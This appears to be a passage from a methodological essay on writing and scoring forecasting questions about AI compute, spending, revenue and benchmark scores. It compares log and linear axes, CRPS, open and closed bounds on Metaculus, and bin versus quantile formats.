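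The other solution is to set `range_min` to 0 and `zero_point` to a negative number, which makes the axis roughly linear near zero and logarithmic higher up. If `range_max` is 10²⁷ and `zero_point` is −10²³, the first 7.5% of the axis covers 0 to 10²³ FLOP. The next factor of ten takes up 18%, and each one after that takes up about 25%.

Statisticians use the same trick when they add a constant before taking logs. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) gives the rule of thumb that the constant makes little difference to values more than five times its size, and almost none to values more than fifty times its size. A question writer could therefore set the constant to a fifth of the smallest amount of compute that anyone cares about.

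Negative answers are harder to fit on a logarithmic scale. Metaculus also has a question on how much larger the biggest AI model from non-authoritarian states will be than the biggest from authoritarian states in 2030, with an estimate of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The answer would be negative if authoritarian states took the lead. An axis that extends far below zero needs an even lower `zero_point`, which removes most of the detail around zero.

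### Log scores on the two axes

Changing the axis changes everyone's log score by the same amount. Let $u = g(x)$ be the position of the outcome $x$ on some new axis, where $g$ is smooth and always increasing. A forecaster's probability for a tiny interval around the outcome is the same on either axis, so $f_u(u)\,du = f_x(x)\,dx$. Dividing by $du = g'(x)\,dx$ and taking logs gives

$$\ln f_u(u) = \ln f_x(x) - \ln g'(x)$$

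The last term depends only on the axis and the outcome, so it cancels when one forecaster's score is subtracted from another's. For forecasters $A$ and $B$,

$$\ln f_u^A(u) - \ln f_u^B(u) = \ln f_x^A(x) - \ln f_x^B(x)$$

The Peer score averages these differences, so it stays the same. The Baseline score changes because it compares a forecaster with the flat forecast, and a forecast that is flat on a log axis is a different probability distribution from one that is flat on a linear axis.

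Suppose Dana's forecast for the invented question is a bell curve on the log axis, centred on 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. She therefore gives a probability of about 68% to values within a factor of two of the centre. Eli's curve is equally wide but centred on 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run turns out to be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and both bounds of the question are closed.

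| | Baseline score, linear axis | Baseline score, log axis |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | +108.6 | +55.5 |
| Eli | +97.1 | +44.0 |
| Dana's lead | 11.5 | 11.5 |

The linear axis adds 53 points to both scores, because its flat forecast puts little probability near 5 × 10²⁶ and is easy to beat. If the outcome were 5 × 10²⁷, the linear axis would subtract 62 points from each score. Average Baseline scores are therefore a poor measure of forecasting skill unless the questions have similar axes.

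### Limits that break the exact result

Metaculus limits how flat or steep a forecast can be, so the curve it scores isn't exactly the one the forecaster has in mind. It requires the cumulative curve to rise by at least 0.00005 and no more than 0.2 in every cell. The platform's sample code meets the minimum by giving the forecast 99% of the weight and a flat forecast 1%. These rules prevent infinite penalties and keep density between 0.01 and roughly 35, compared with about 1 for a flat forecast. The best possible Baseline score on a continuous question is +183.

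The 1% floor is spread evenly along whichever axis the question uses, so which forecasts it helps depends on the axis. Suppose the largest run is only 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an outcome to which Dana gave little probability and Eli almost none. Their true curves differ by 6.0 in log score, but the floor and the cells reduce the gap to 4.9 on the linear axis and 2.6 on the log axis.

Eli benefits more on the log axis because the floor multiplies his density at the outcome by about thirty, compared with three on the linear axis. The distortion is tiny when the outcome falls where both forecasters assigned plenty of probability.

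The axis also affects how sharp a forecast can be. No cell can hold more than 20%, so even a completely certain forecaster must spread her probability over about five cells. On the log axis, five cells always cover a 19% increase in compute. On the linear axis, they cover 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is very precise near 10²⁸ but at the bottom of the range covers everything from 10²⁵ to 2.6 × 10²⁶.

### CRPS depends on the axis

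CRPS measures how far a forecast lies from the outcome, so the score depends on whether that distance is measured in FLOP or in factors of ten. If a forecaster puts all their probability on a single number, CRPS equals the size of their error. Suppose the true value is $x$, one forecaster is too high by a factor of $k$, and another is too low by the same factor. Their errors in FLOP are $(k-1)x$ and $(1 - 1/k)x$, so the first is $k$ times the second.

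Whole distributions behave much the same way. The next table shows two forecasts as wide as Dana's, again with an outcome of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Forecast | CRPS in FLOP (lower is better) | CRPS in factors of ten (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Median three times too high | 7.0 × 10²⁶ | 0.32 |
| Median three times too low | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 0.32 |

The two forecasts tie under CRPS on the log axis and under the log score on either axis. Their scores differ only under CRPS in raw FLOP, by a factor of three. Raw CRPS is still a proper scoring rule, but ranking forecasters by it would favour those who err low over those who err high by the same ratio.

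Bosse and colleagues studied this problem in epidemic forecasting, where case numbers also grow exponentially. They argue for taking logs of both the forecast and the outcome before computing CRPS. The score then approximates a relative error. It also measures how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate, because the error in the log after $t$ years is $t$ times the error in the average growth rate.

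Suppose a forecaster expects training compute to grow fourfold each year for three years, and it grows fivefold each year instead. The raw error is 6.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP if compute starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, but a tenth of that if it starts at 10²⁵, even though the mistake about growth is the same. On a log scale, the error is equal in both cases.

They tested the idea on seven models' forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations, made between March 2021 and December 2022. They added 1 to every number to handle zeros, and scored the models with a quantile-based approximation of CRPS. When they switched to the log scale, the models' ranking on a single forecast mostly stayed the same. The ranking on scores averaged over many dates and places changed considerably, although the combined forecast of all the teams came first on both scales.

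On the raw scale, models were penalized most for predicting further growth after a peak. The log scale penalized them more for missing the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low. With the switch to the log scale, one model that often overshot moved up the ranking for cases, while a simple baseline that often gave substantial probability to zero moved down.

Taking the log of the CRPS after scoring, rather than of the forecast and outcome before scoring, makes the rule improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, a forecaster scored best under that improper rule by reporting a standard deviation of 0.9 when the true one was 1.

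A serious objection to log scales is that larger raw errors can do more harm. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that forecasts for places with many cases should dominate the average, because people should care about those forecasts most. An electricity company planning for data centres could make the same argument about compute, since a factor-of-two error costs far more for a huge training run than for a small one.

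Scoring on a log scale can also give very small quantities too much weight. Bosse and colleagues suggest combining scores on several scales, weighted to reflect forecast users' needs. For questions about the largest training run, a log scale is probably the better default, because most of the uncertainty is about how fast compute will grow.

### When nobody outside the company knows the answer

Forecasts of compute also rely on poor measurements, because AI developers often keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. The 2025 paper *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* uses such estimates to forecast how many models will pass thresholds like the 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act and the 10²⁶ FLOP in a US framework for controlling AI exports. It draws on a database from the research group Epoch AI that covers more than 450 models.

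In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of his company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

An error of this kind changes the score much more on a binary question with a nearby threshold than on a numeric question. If a model took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP but the public estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁶, the two figures are 12 cells apart on the log axis from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸, or 6% of the axis. A forecaster with a median of 1.5 × 10²⁶ and a curve as wide as Dana's would get a Baseline score of +67 if the question resolved to the estimate and +49 if it resolved to the true figure. Her curve implies a 72% chance of at least 10²⁶, so on a binary question with that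 threshold she would get +53 with the estimate and −84 with the true figure.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. When the question opened, Epoch AI's highest estimate was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, so a factor-of-two error in a later estimate could decide the answer.

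Questions about the *largest* run are also biased upward, because if the estimates for several leading models are noisy, the top-ranked model is likely to be one whose estimate is too high. A log scale reduces the effect of this error on scores but doesn't remove the error.

Binary questions have one advantage here, because companies may reveal only which side of a threshold they are on. "Less than 10²⁶" resolves a yes-or-no question at 10²⁶, but it gives a numeric question only an upper limit. The statement still has to identify the model. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reported that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter replied that, with the word "most" describing the models covered, Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have exceeded 10²⁶.

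Question writers can avoid disputed estimates by relying on an official finding, but officials may never make one. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would find before 2026 that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The community gave this a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question in January 2025.

In a more recent Metaculus question, forecasters predict the "highest estimated computation" in large training runs, so their target is the published estimate. A forecaster who thinks those estimates are twice the true amount should therefore double her own estimate of the true amount before submitting it.

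## Open and closed bounds on questions about AI spending

AI spending grows so fast that a sensible range can become too small within weeks. On 26 January 2026, Otto (2026) reported in *Microsoft and Meta earnings preview* that analysts expected the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, on things like data centres and chips, to rise from $383 billion in 2025 to almost $500 billion in 2026. Eleven days later, the four companies other than Apple had forecast about $650 billion for 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026).

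By August, the plans were larger. FutureSearch's *Will there be a significant pullback in AI capital expenditures* (2026) lists $195 to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $220 billion for Amazon and $130 to $145 billion for Meta. That is at least $545 billion before counting Microsoft. An upper bound of $600 billion would have seemed cautious in January, but it would probably have been too low.

### What each kind of bound allows

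Metaculus requires the cumulative curve to reach exactly 100% at a closed upper bound, so forecasters can't place any probability above that bound. If a bound is open, they must place at least 0.1% beyond it, even if they think such an outcome is impossible.

Metaculus illustrates the choice with a candidate's share of the vote. A range from 0 to 100% should have closed bounds because no other result is possible, but a range from 30 to 70% should have open bounds, however unlikely a landslide seems. On a linear axis, spending can have a closed lower bound at zero, as revenue can, but it has no comparable upper limit. If spending exceeded a closed upper bound, forecasters would have been unable to assign any probability to the true answer, and Metaculus would probably have to annul the question.

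Metaculus's guidelines recommend opening any bound that an outcome might pass and avoiding needlessly wide ranges. For questions about AI spending, the first recommendation matters much more.

### Questions that reached the end of their range

A Metaculus question asked for the highest annualised growth in core US consumer prices during 2021. The range ended at 6.5%, the actual figure was higher, and the question resolved as "> 6.5". The resolution doesn't show how far off forecasters were.

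Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) has a similar problem with its later years. It covers several years on one page, with an open upper bound at $1 billion. The first year to resolve came in at $178 million, and the community had forecast a median of $128 million with a 0.2% chance of a cost above the bound. But for the last year listed, the community's 25% quantile is $919 million, and its median and 75% quantile both appear as $1 billion. About half the probability or more seems to lie at or past the bound, so a reader can't tell whether the crowd expects $1.1 billion or $10 billion.

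This was fairly predictable. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* estimates that the hardware and energy cost of the largest final training runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, $178 million becomes just over $1 billion in two years. A writer asking about several years should therefore set either one range that suits the last year as well as the first, or a separate range for each year.

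AI companies' revenue has grown even faster. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) asks about annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at the end of 2025. Its log axis runs from $5 billion to $40 billion, with open bounds at both ends. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ later reported $21.4 billion for OpenAI and roughly $9 billion for Anthropic. Without xAI, the total is about $30.4 billion, which is within the range but above the 75th percentile of the community's March 2025 forecast, $28.3 billion.

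The question was also part of a survey about AI progress in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey's combined forecast was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth.

The same range would have been too low for 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), more than two and a half times the old upper bound.

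Anthropic's 2026 revenue will probably exceed the highest amount listed in *Anthropic Revenue in 2026*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. The bins stop at $50 billion, and anything higher counts as "Other", to which traders gave a 4% chance in November 2025. According to Anthropic's own figures, collected by Willison (2026), its annualised revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, over $30 billion in early April and over $47 billion in May. Epoch AI cites a report that it reached $65 billion by the end of July. Interpolating between these figures gives roughly $20 billion of revenue in the first seven months. Five more months at the July rate would add $27 billion, so only modest further growth would take the year's total past $50 billion.

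An unclear definition can also decide whether an outcome is in range. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figure of $359 billion for the four companies' capital spending in 2025, while a Manifold market, *Google, Amazon, Meta & Microsoft Total Capex for 2027*, quotes an estimate of $427 billion from RBC Wealth Management. An upper bound of $400 billion would put the first figure inside the range and the second outside. The market's rules specify cash spending and generally exclude finance leases. However, its lowest option reads ">400 Billion", presumably a typo for "<400 Billion", and as written it overlaps all the others.

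### How Metaculus scores an outcome past the bound

Because the flat forecast behind the Baseline score leaves 5% beyond each open bound, its density $b$, on an axis rescaled to length 1, is 1 with two closed bounds, 0.95 with one open bound and 0.9 with two open bounds. For an outcome at position $u$ inside the range, the score is

$$\text{Baseline}_{\text{inside}} = 100 \times \frac{\ln f(u) - \ln b}{2}$$

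Past the bound, where only the total out-of-range probability $P$ counts, Metaculus scores the forecast "like a binary question". If the reference is the flat forecast's 5%, the formula becomes

$$\text{Baseline}_{\text{beyond}} = 100 \times \frac{\ln P - \ln 0.05}{2}$$

The Scores FAQ doesn't state the reference probability for this case, but its published limits fit 5% much better than the 50% used for an ordinary binary question. Under the binary formula, a forecaster who assigned the minimum 0.1% beyond the bound would score −897, far below the −230 limit for continuous questions.

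| Probability beyond the bound | Baseline score if the outcome lands there |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (the minimum) | −196 |
| 1% | −80 |
| 5% | 0 |
| 20% | +69 |
| 50% | +115 |
| 99% (the maximum with one open bound) | +149 |

The maximum is 99% because the platform's floor keeps 1% of every forecast inside the range.

A forecaster who is slightly too sure that the range is wide enough can therefore lose many points. On the training-cost question, the community gave a 0.2% probability to costs above $1 billion, and would have scored −161 if the first year's cost had passed that amount. The revenue question shows how much the score depends on a part of the forecast that people may hardly look at. Metaculus asked another group the same revenue question, with the same range, in February 2025.

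| Forecast of combined revenue | Median | Probability above $40 billion | Baseline score if above $40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, earlier snapshot | $15.7 billion | 15.0% | +55 |
| Second group, February 2025 | $18.2 billion | 4.7% | −3 |
| Original question, March 2025 | $17.5 billion | 12.9% | +47 |

The second group had the highest median and would have had the worst score. Each forecast came from only seven to nine people, so one or two of them could easily have produced the difference in the tails.

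The same forecast can also get very different scores for nearly identical outcomes on either side of the bound. For example, suppose a forecast is a logistic curve, which resembles a bell curve with heavier tails, fitted to the March 2025 quantiles. It would have scored about −26 if revenue had come in just under $40 billion, because its density there is low, but +47 if revenue had come in just over $40 billion, because the whole upper tail would have counted.

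### A near miss and an absurd forecast

When the outcome is above an open upper bound, a forecast's score depends on how much probability it placed above the bound, not on how close it came to the actual figure. Suppose a question about the four companies' spending in 2026 has a range of $0 to $600 billion with an open upper bound, and the total comes to $750 billion. Dana expected $700 billion, with a standard deviation of $60 billion, which put 95% of her probability above the bound. Eli expected $7 trillion, with a standard deviation of $600 billion, and put 99% there, the maximum allowed, so he scores higher than Dana even though her estimate was much closer.

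Dana scores +147 and Eli scores +149. Eli was wrong by a factor of nine, but he wins because he was more confident that the total would pass $600 billion. If both had put 20% above the bound, they would have tied at +69, regardless of which totals above the bound each had in mind.

The scoring rule is still proper, but it gives forecasters no reason to think about amounts above $600 billion and no way to report what they think about them.

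Peer scores don't help, because they compare the same two out-of-range probabilities. A distance-sensitive rule such as CRPS wouldn't help either, because it can't measure how far a forecast's tail lies from the outcome if forecasters never submitted the shape of that tail. Metaculus considered distance-sensitive rules when it redesigned its scores, and many of the users it surveyed found it counterintuitive that the log score gives a forecast no credit for being near the outcome. Opinion was fairly split, and Metaculus kept the log score.

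### What a wider range costs

The obvious remedy is a longer range, but this also raises the Baseline score of an unchanged forecast. The revenue question has a log axis that starts at $5 billion, so moving the upper bound from $40 billion (8 times the lower bound) to $320 billion (64 times) would exactly double the axis's length. The density of an unchanged forecast would also double, and each doubling adds about 35 points to the Baseline score (100 × ln 2 ÷ 2). For revenue of $30.4 billion, the fitted March 2025 forecast would score +30 instead of −5. Metaculus reported in November 2023 that the average Baseline score on continuous questions was +13, so one doubling of the range adds more than twice the average score. Question writers who choose wide ranges can therefore make a site's track record look impressive without intending to.

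Peer scores hardly change unless the outcome lies between $40 billion and $320 billion. For those outcomes, peer scores under the shorter range depend only on how much probability forecasters put above $40 billion, while scores under the longer range also depend on where above $40 billion they put it.

Widening the range makes the cells coarser, but only slightly on a log axis. Each of the 200 cells covers a 1.0% increase in revenue on the original range and 2.1% on the doubled one, which is still far finer than anyone can forecast. On a linear axis, each cell would grow from $175 million to about $1.6 billion, or 16% of a revenue of $10 billion. The advice to avoid wide ranges therefore makes sense for linear axes but matters little for AI spending and revenue on a log axis. A range up to ten times the current amount, with an open bound at the top, seems a reasonable default for a question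 about the next year or two.

### Asking for quantiles with no range at all

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding forecasting records, for quantiles. One question was how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

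Asking for quantiles spares the question writer the hardest decision, which is choosing a range. To set one, the writer would have to guess in 2022 how expensive training could be in 2050, and a bad guess would hide part of everyone's forecast. Forecasters who give quantiles decide where their own upper tails begin, so someone who expects a trillion-dollar training run can enter that number.

A *quantile score* can then tell Dana from Eli. For a quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ (0.95 for the 95% quantile) and an outcome $x$, the penalty is

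$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \tau\,(x - q) & \text{if } x \ge q \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - x) & \text{if } x < q \end{cases}$$

Dana's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 601, 700 and 799 billion dollars. With spending at 750 billion, her penalties add up to 35 billion. Eli's quantiles are ten times hers, and his penalties add up to about 8,490 billion. Because the penalties are in dollars, they share raw CRPS's bias against forecasts that are too high, unless the scorer takes logs first.

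Inflation is a separate problem for questions with long horizons. In its checklist for approving questions, Metaculus prefers inflation-adjusted amounts when a question resolves ten or more years out. At 3% inflation, prices double in about 24 years, so a forecast of AI spending in 2050 that isn't adjusted for inflation depends on expected inflation as well as on expectations about AI.

Analysts also have to assume a shape for the distribution when they need an interval that the quantiles don't give directly. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's answers with the inputs to a forecasting model from Epoch AI. It infers annual growth in spending from the medians of participants' 5% and 95% quantiles for 2024 and 2050, and presents the result alongside Epoch AI's 80% interval. But the 5% and 95% quantiles enclose 90% of the probability, so getting an 80%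 interval from them requires such an assumption. If the distribution is a bell curve on a log scale, the 80% interval is 78% as wide as the 90% interval on that scale.

Uncertainty about growth also can't be calculated from separate forecasts for two dates without knowing how they are correlated, and this would be true with ranges too. Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation for spending is 0.3 orders of magnitude in 2024 and 0.5 in 2050. If growth doesn't depend on the starting level, the standard deviation for total growth is 0.4, since 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.5². Calculating growth from the 95% quantile for 2024 to the 95% quantile for 2050 implies a standard deviation of only 0.2, half the correct value. A question about the growth rate would avoid this problem.

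The largest gap in a forecast given as quantiles is beyond the last quantile. Suppose a forecaster's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for some year's spending are $350 billion, $700 billion and $1.4 trillion. She has put a 5% chance on spending above $1.4 trillion but hasn't said how far above it might go. A bell curve on a log axis fits all three numbers and gives a 0.05% chance of more than $2.8 trillion. A logistic curve, the shape behind Metaculus's sliders, fits them equally well and gives 0.28%, more than five times as much. Asking for a 99% quantile as well would narrow the gap, but forecasters may find that number hard to judge.

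## Bins and quantiles in questions about benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, and most benchmarks give a score from 0 to 100%. Even with these fixed limits, the range for a forecasting question can be hard to choose, because scores can stay near zero for a year and then jump most of the way to 100%. Forecasters have often missed such jumps.

### Early forecasts of MATH, MMLU and other tests

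In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks at the end of June each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two covered video recognition and images altered to fool a model. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind drew a probability distribution for each score and competed for $5,000 per benchmark. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt (2022) compared the first forecasts with the results.

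| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. With four independent questions, a calibrated crowd would miss at least two about 5% of the time. These questions weren't independent, though, since one better language model can raise both scores.

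The MATH result also depended on a coincidence. The record was about 7% until the day the question resolved, when a new model's developers published a score of 50.3%. If they had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A good forecast probably needed two peaks, one near the old record and one far above it.

Hypermind's tool made such a forecast hard to enter because it limited how wide a distribution could be. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said he would have given high scores more weight if he could have combined several curves, as on Metaculus. Even then, he thought it 90% likely that 50.3% would have been above his 95% quantile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety to forecast the 2026 MATH score, using a tool without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75% quantile of that forecast, so the tool explains only part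 of the miss.

A year later, the MATH result was 69.6%, within Hypermind's distribution, but the MMLU result was again far outside the distribution Hypermind had given for it. Steinhardt (2023) judged in *AI forecasting two years in* that Metaculus had done better than Hypermind. This is weak evidence about the two crowds' tools, because the crowds also differed in their members and closing dates.

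Asking for quantiles didn't prevent surprises either. In the first round of the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the 95% quantile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%. Models passed 55% a year early.

The funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) commissioned a larger set of questions from Metaculus in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. All asked for a distribution over a number, and Prieto scored the Metaculus Prediction at the time each question closed. Its average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all continuous questions on the site. A flat forecast scores 0, and the Metaculus Prediction did no better than that on about 30% of the questions.

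Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no bias towards fast or slow progress, partly because forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in compute and research papers, and these errors cancelled out.

Thirty-two of the questions were about benchmarks. Progress was faster than the forecast's upper quartile in 15 of them, compared with about eight expected from calibrated forecasts. In eight, the result was beyond the 90% quantile, compared with an expected three.

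Some of these misses were small in absolute terms. For the best score on COCO, an object-detection test, the crowd put half its probability between 57.32 and 57.61. The result was 58.70, only 2% above the median but at about the 97% quantile. The crowd had expected the record to stand, but a new paper reported a higher score about a month after the question closed.

### How quickly bins go stale

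ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the goal, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

A multiple-choice question written that month about the highest score in November might have had bins of under 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 10%, 10 to 20% and over 20%. The range would have looked generous, since the top bin started at 40 times the record.

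| When | Model | Score, standard setup | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Under 1% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Under 1% |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 5 to 10% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Over 20% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Over 20% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Over 20% |

The spring score comes from *Gap between human frontier models*, the summer score from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

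From September, everyone could put 99% probability on the top bin, so the question no longer separated a forecaster who expected a score of 65% from one who expected 95%. With five equal bins of 20 points, most people in March would probably have put nearly all their probability in the lowest bin, whether they expected a score of 1% or 15%. More bins would help at both ends, although the way a question writer splits the options can change people's answers.

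A question that asks for quantiles doesn't need rewriting. A forecaster might have given a median of 3% and a 95% quantile of 20% in March, then raised them to 70% and 90% in September. Her March forecast would still have been badly wrong, but the gap between it and the result would show the size of the error.

In either format, the question has to specify the test setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, in which the model carries forward only the notes it saves, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests. Within the standard setup, ARC Prize measured scores from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter, about 30 points above its standard score.

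### Fixed bins and fixed probabilities

Forecasters can either assign probabilities to preset ranges of scores (bins) or estimate the scores at preset cumulative probabilities (quantiles), usually 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

Suppose Dana is forecasting next year's best score on a hypothetical benchmark. She gives 5% to a score of 20% or less, 10% to 20–40%, 50% to 40–60%, 30% to 60–80% and 5% to anything higher. If she spreads her probability evenly within each bin, her 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles are scores of 20%, 44%, 54%, 67% and 80%.

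The best score turns out to be 70%. Like Dana, Eli gave 30% to the correct bin, but he put 50% on the lowest bin and only 5% on 40–60%. He used the same five probabilities as Dana but assigned them to the bins differently. The ordinary Brier score ignores the order of the bins, so both forecasts score 0.755 on the 0-to-2 version.

The *ordinal Brier score* treats the five bins as four yes-or-no questions, one for each boundary. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, give the formula for $M$ ordered options:

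$$\text{ordinal Brier} = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}(F_m - D_m)^2$$

Here $F_m$ is the probability given to option $m$ and all options below it, and $D_m$ is 1 if the outcome was in one of those options and 0 otherwise. This is the ranked probability score from the wind farm example, divided by the number of boundaries.

| Was the score at or below... | Dana | Eli | Truth | Dana's squared gap | Eli's squared gap |
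|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%? | 5% | 50% | No | 0.0025 | 0.2500 |
| 40%? | 15% | 60% | No | 0.0225 | 0.3600 |
| 60%? | 65% | 65% | No | 0.4225 | 0.4225 |
| 80%? | 95% | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.11** | **0.26** |

Dana now does much better, because most of her misplaced probability was in the bin next to the correct one. The score penalizes Eli's 50% on the lowest bin at three boundaries, but Dana's 50% on the 40–60% bin at only one.

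The ordinal score still depends on where the boundaries are. If the best score had been 59% instead of 61%, Dana's penalty would have fallen from 0.11 to 0.04, but a best score of 79% would have left it at 0.11. Quantile penalties grow with the distance between each quantile and the outcome, so they have no such jumps.

### Which format finds good forecasters

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues report the largest direct comparison of the two formats in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*. They recruited 1,147 people online, aged 17 to 84, for a series of seven surveys, five of which consisted mainly of forecasting. The questions covered various topics, including the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble on a given day. Participants either divided 100% among five bins or gave values for the five usual quantiles.

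The researchers' poster describes five sets of six questions, but the abstract of their preprint, also titled *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, gives a total of 36. Each participant answered two of the sets in both the first and fifth surveys, switching formats between bins and quantiles the second time, and answered the other three sets in the surveys between. Zhu and colleagues scored bins with the ordinal Brier score and quantiles with the S-score, a rule for quantile forecasts.

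They wanted to know whether people who did well on some questions also did well on others. If not, a ranking of forecasters mostly reflects luck.

| Measure | Bins | Quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and fifth surveys | .26 | .58 |
| Share of variance in those surveys' accuracy explained by the three surveys between | .17 | .66 |
| Internal consistency of six questions, first survey | .06 to .50 | .54 to .71 |
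| Internal consistency of six questions, fifth survey | .11 to .56 | .66 to .76 |

*Internal consistency* here means Cronbach's alpha, which is near 1 when every question in a set ranks people in much the same order and near 0 when the questions have nothing in common. Alpha was higher for quantiles than for bins in all five sets in both surveys. The gap was widest for one set in the fifth survey, where alpha was .11 for bins and .73 for quantiles, and narrowest for another set in the first survey, where it was .45 for bins and .54 for quantiles.

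These figures imply a large saving in questions. A standard formula, due to Spearman and Brown, predicts the consistency of a test $n$ times as long from the consistency $\alpha$ of the original:

$$\alpha_n = \frac{n\alpha}{1 + (n-1)\alpha}$$

In the first survey, the average was .34 for bins and .63 for quantiles. By this formula, a bin questionnaire would need about 20 questions to match a quantile questionnaire with six.

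Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest why bins do worse. When an outcome was close to what people expected, forecasters' scores on bin questions bunched together, so the question hardly separated good forecasters from mediocre ones. When an outcome was far from expectations, only poor forecasters who had given extreme probabilities could get a perfect score, by luck. With the ARC-AGI-3 bins, for example, someone who knew nothing about AI and put 100% on "over 20%" in March would have beaten everyone who had looked at the benchmark scores. In the quantile format, that person would have had to name specific benchmark scores, and most wild guesses would have hurt their forecasting score.

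However, Zhu and colleagues report that errors and signs of poor comprehension were more common with quantiles than with bins. Some participants gave five values that didn't rise from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. Some of these lists ran backwards, and others rose and then fell like a bell curve, as if the person had been entering probabilities instead of values. The researchers still recommend quantiles, especially for spotting talented forecasters, but want better interfaces. Software could at least reject a list that runs backwards and draw the curve that the answers imply.

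This is good evidence that quantiles rank people more reliably, but not that they produce more accurate forecasts. A person whose quantiles are always far too low gets consistently bad scores, which makes the ranking more reliable without improving the forecasts. Some of the advantage may even come from the confusion. If the same people misread the quantile question in every survey, they will score badly every time, and the format will partly measure who understood the instructions.

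The two sets of scores come from different scoring rules, so they can't show which format is more accurate. A fairer test would convert each person's quantiles into probabilities for the five bins and score both versions with the ordinal Brier score. The participants were members of the public answering questions on mixed topics, so the size of the advantage may differ for AI researchers forecasting benchmarks.

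A question writer who wants to find the best forecasters of benchmark scores should probably ask for quantiles. Bins are a reasonable choice for a one-off survey of people who have never forecast before, as long as the scores are likely to fall in the middle bins.

### When a score approaches 100%

A model that improves from 98% to 99% halves its error rate, but its score rises by only one percentage point, the same as that of a model that improves from 50% to 51%. That halving matters to anyone who relies on the model for long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and each succeeds independently, a model with a 98% success rate per step completes the job 13% of the time, and a model with a 99% rate completes it 37% of the time.

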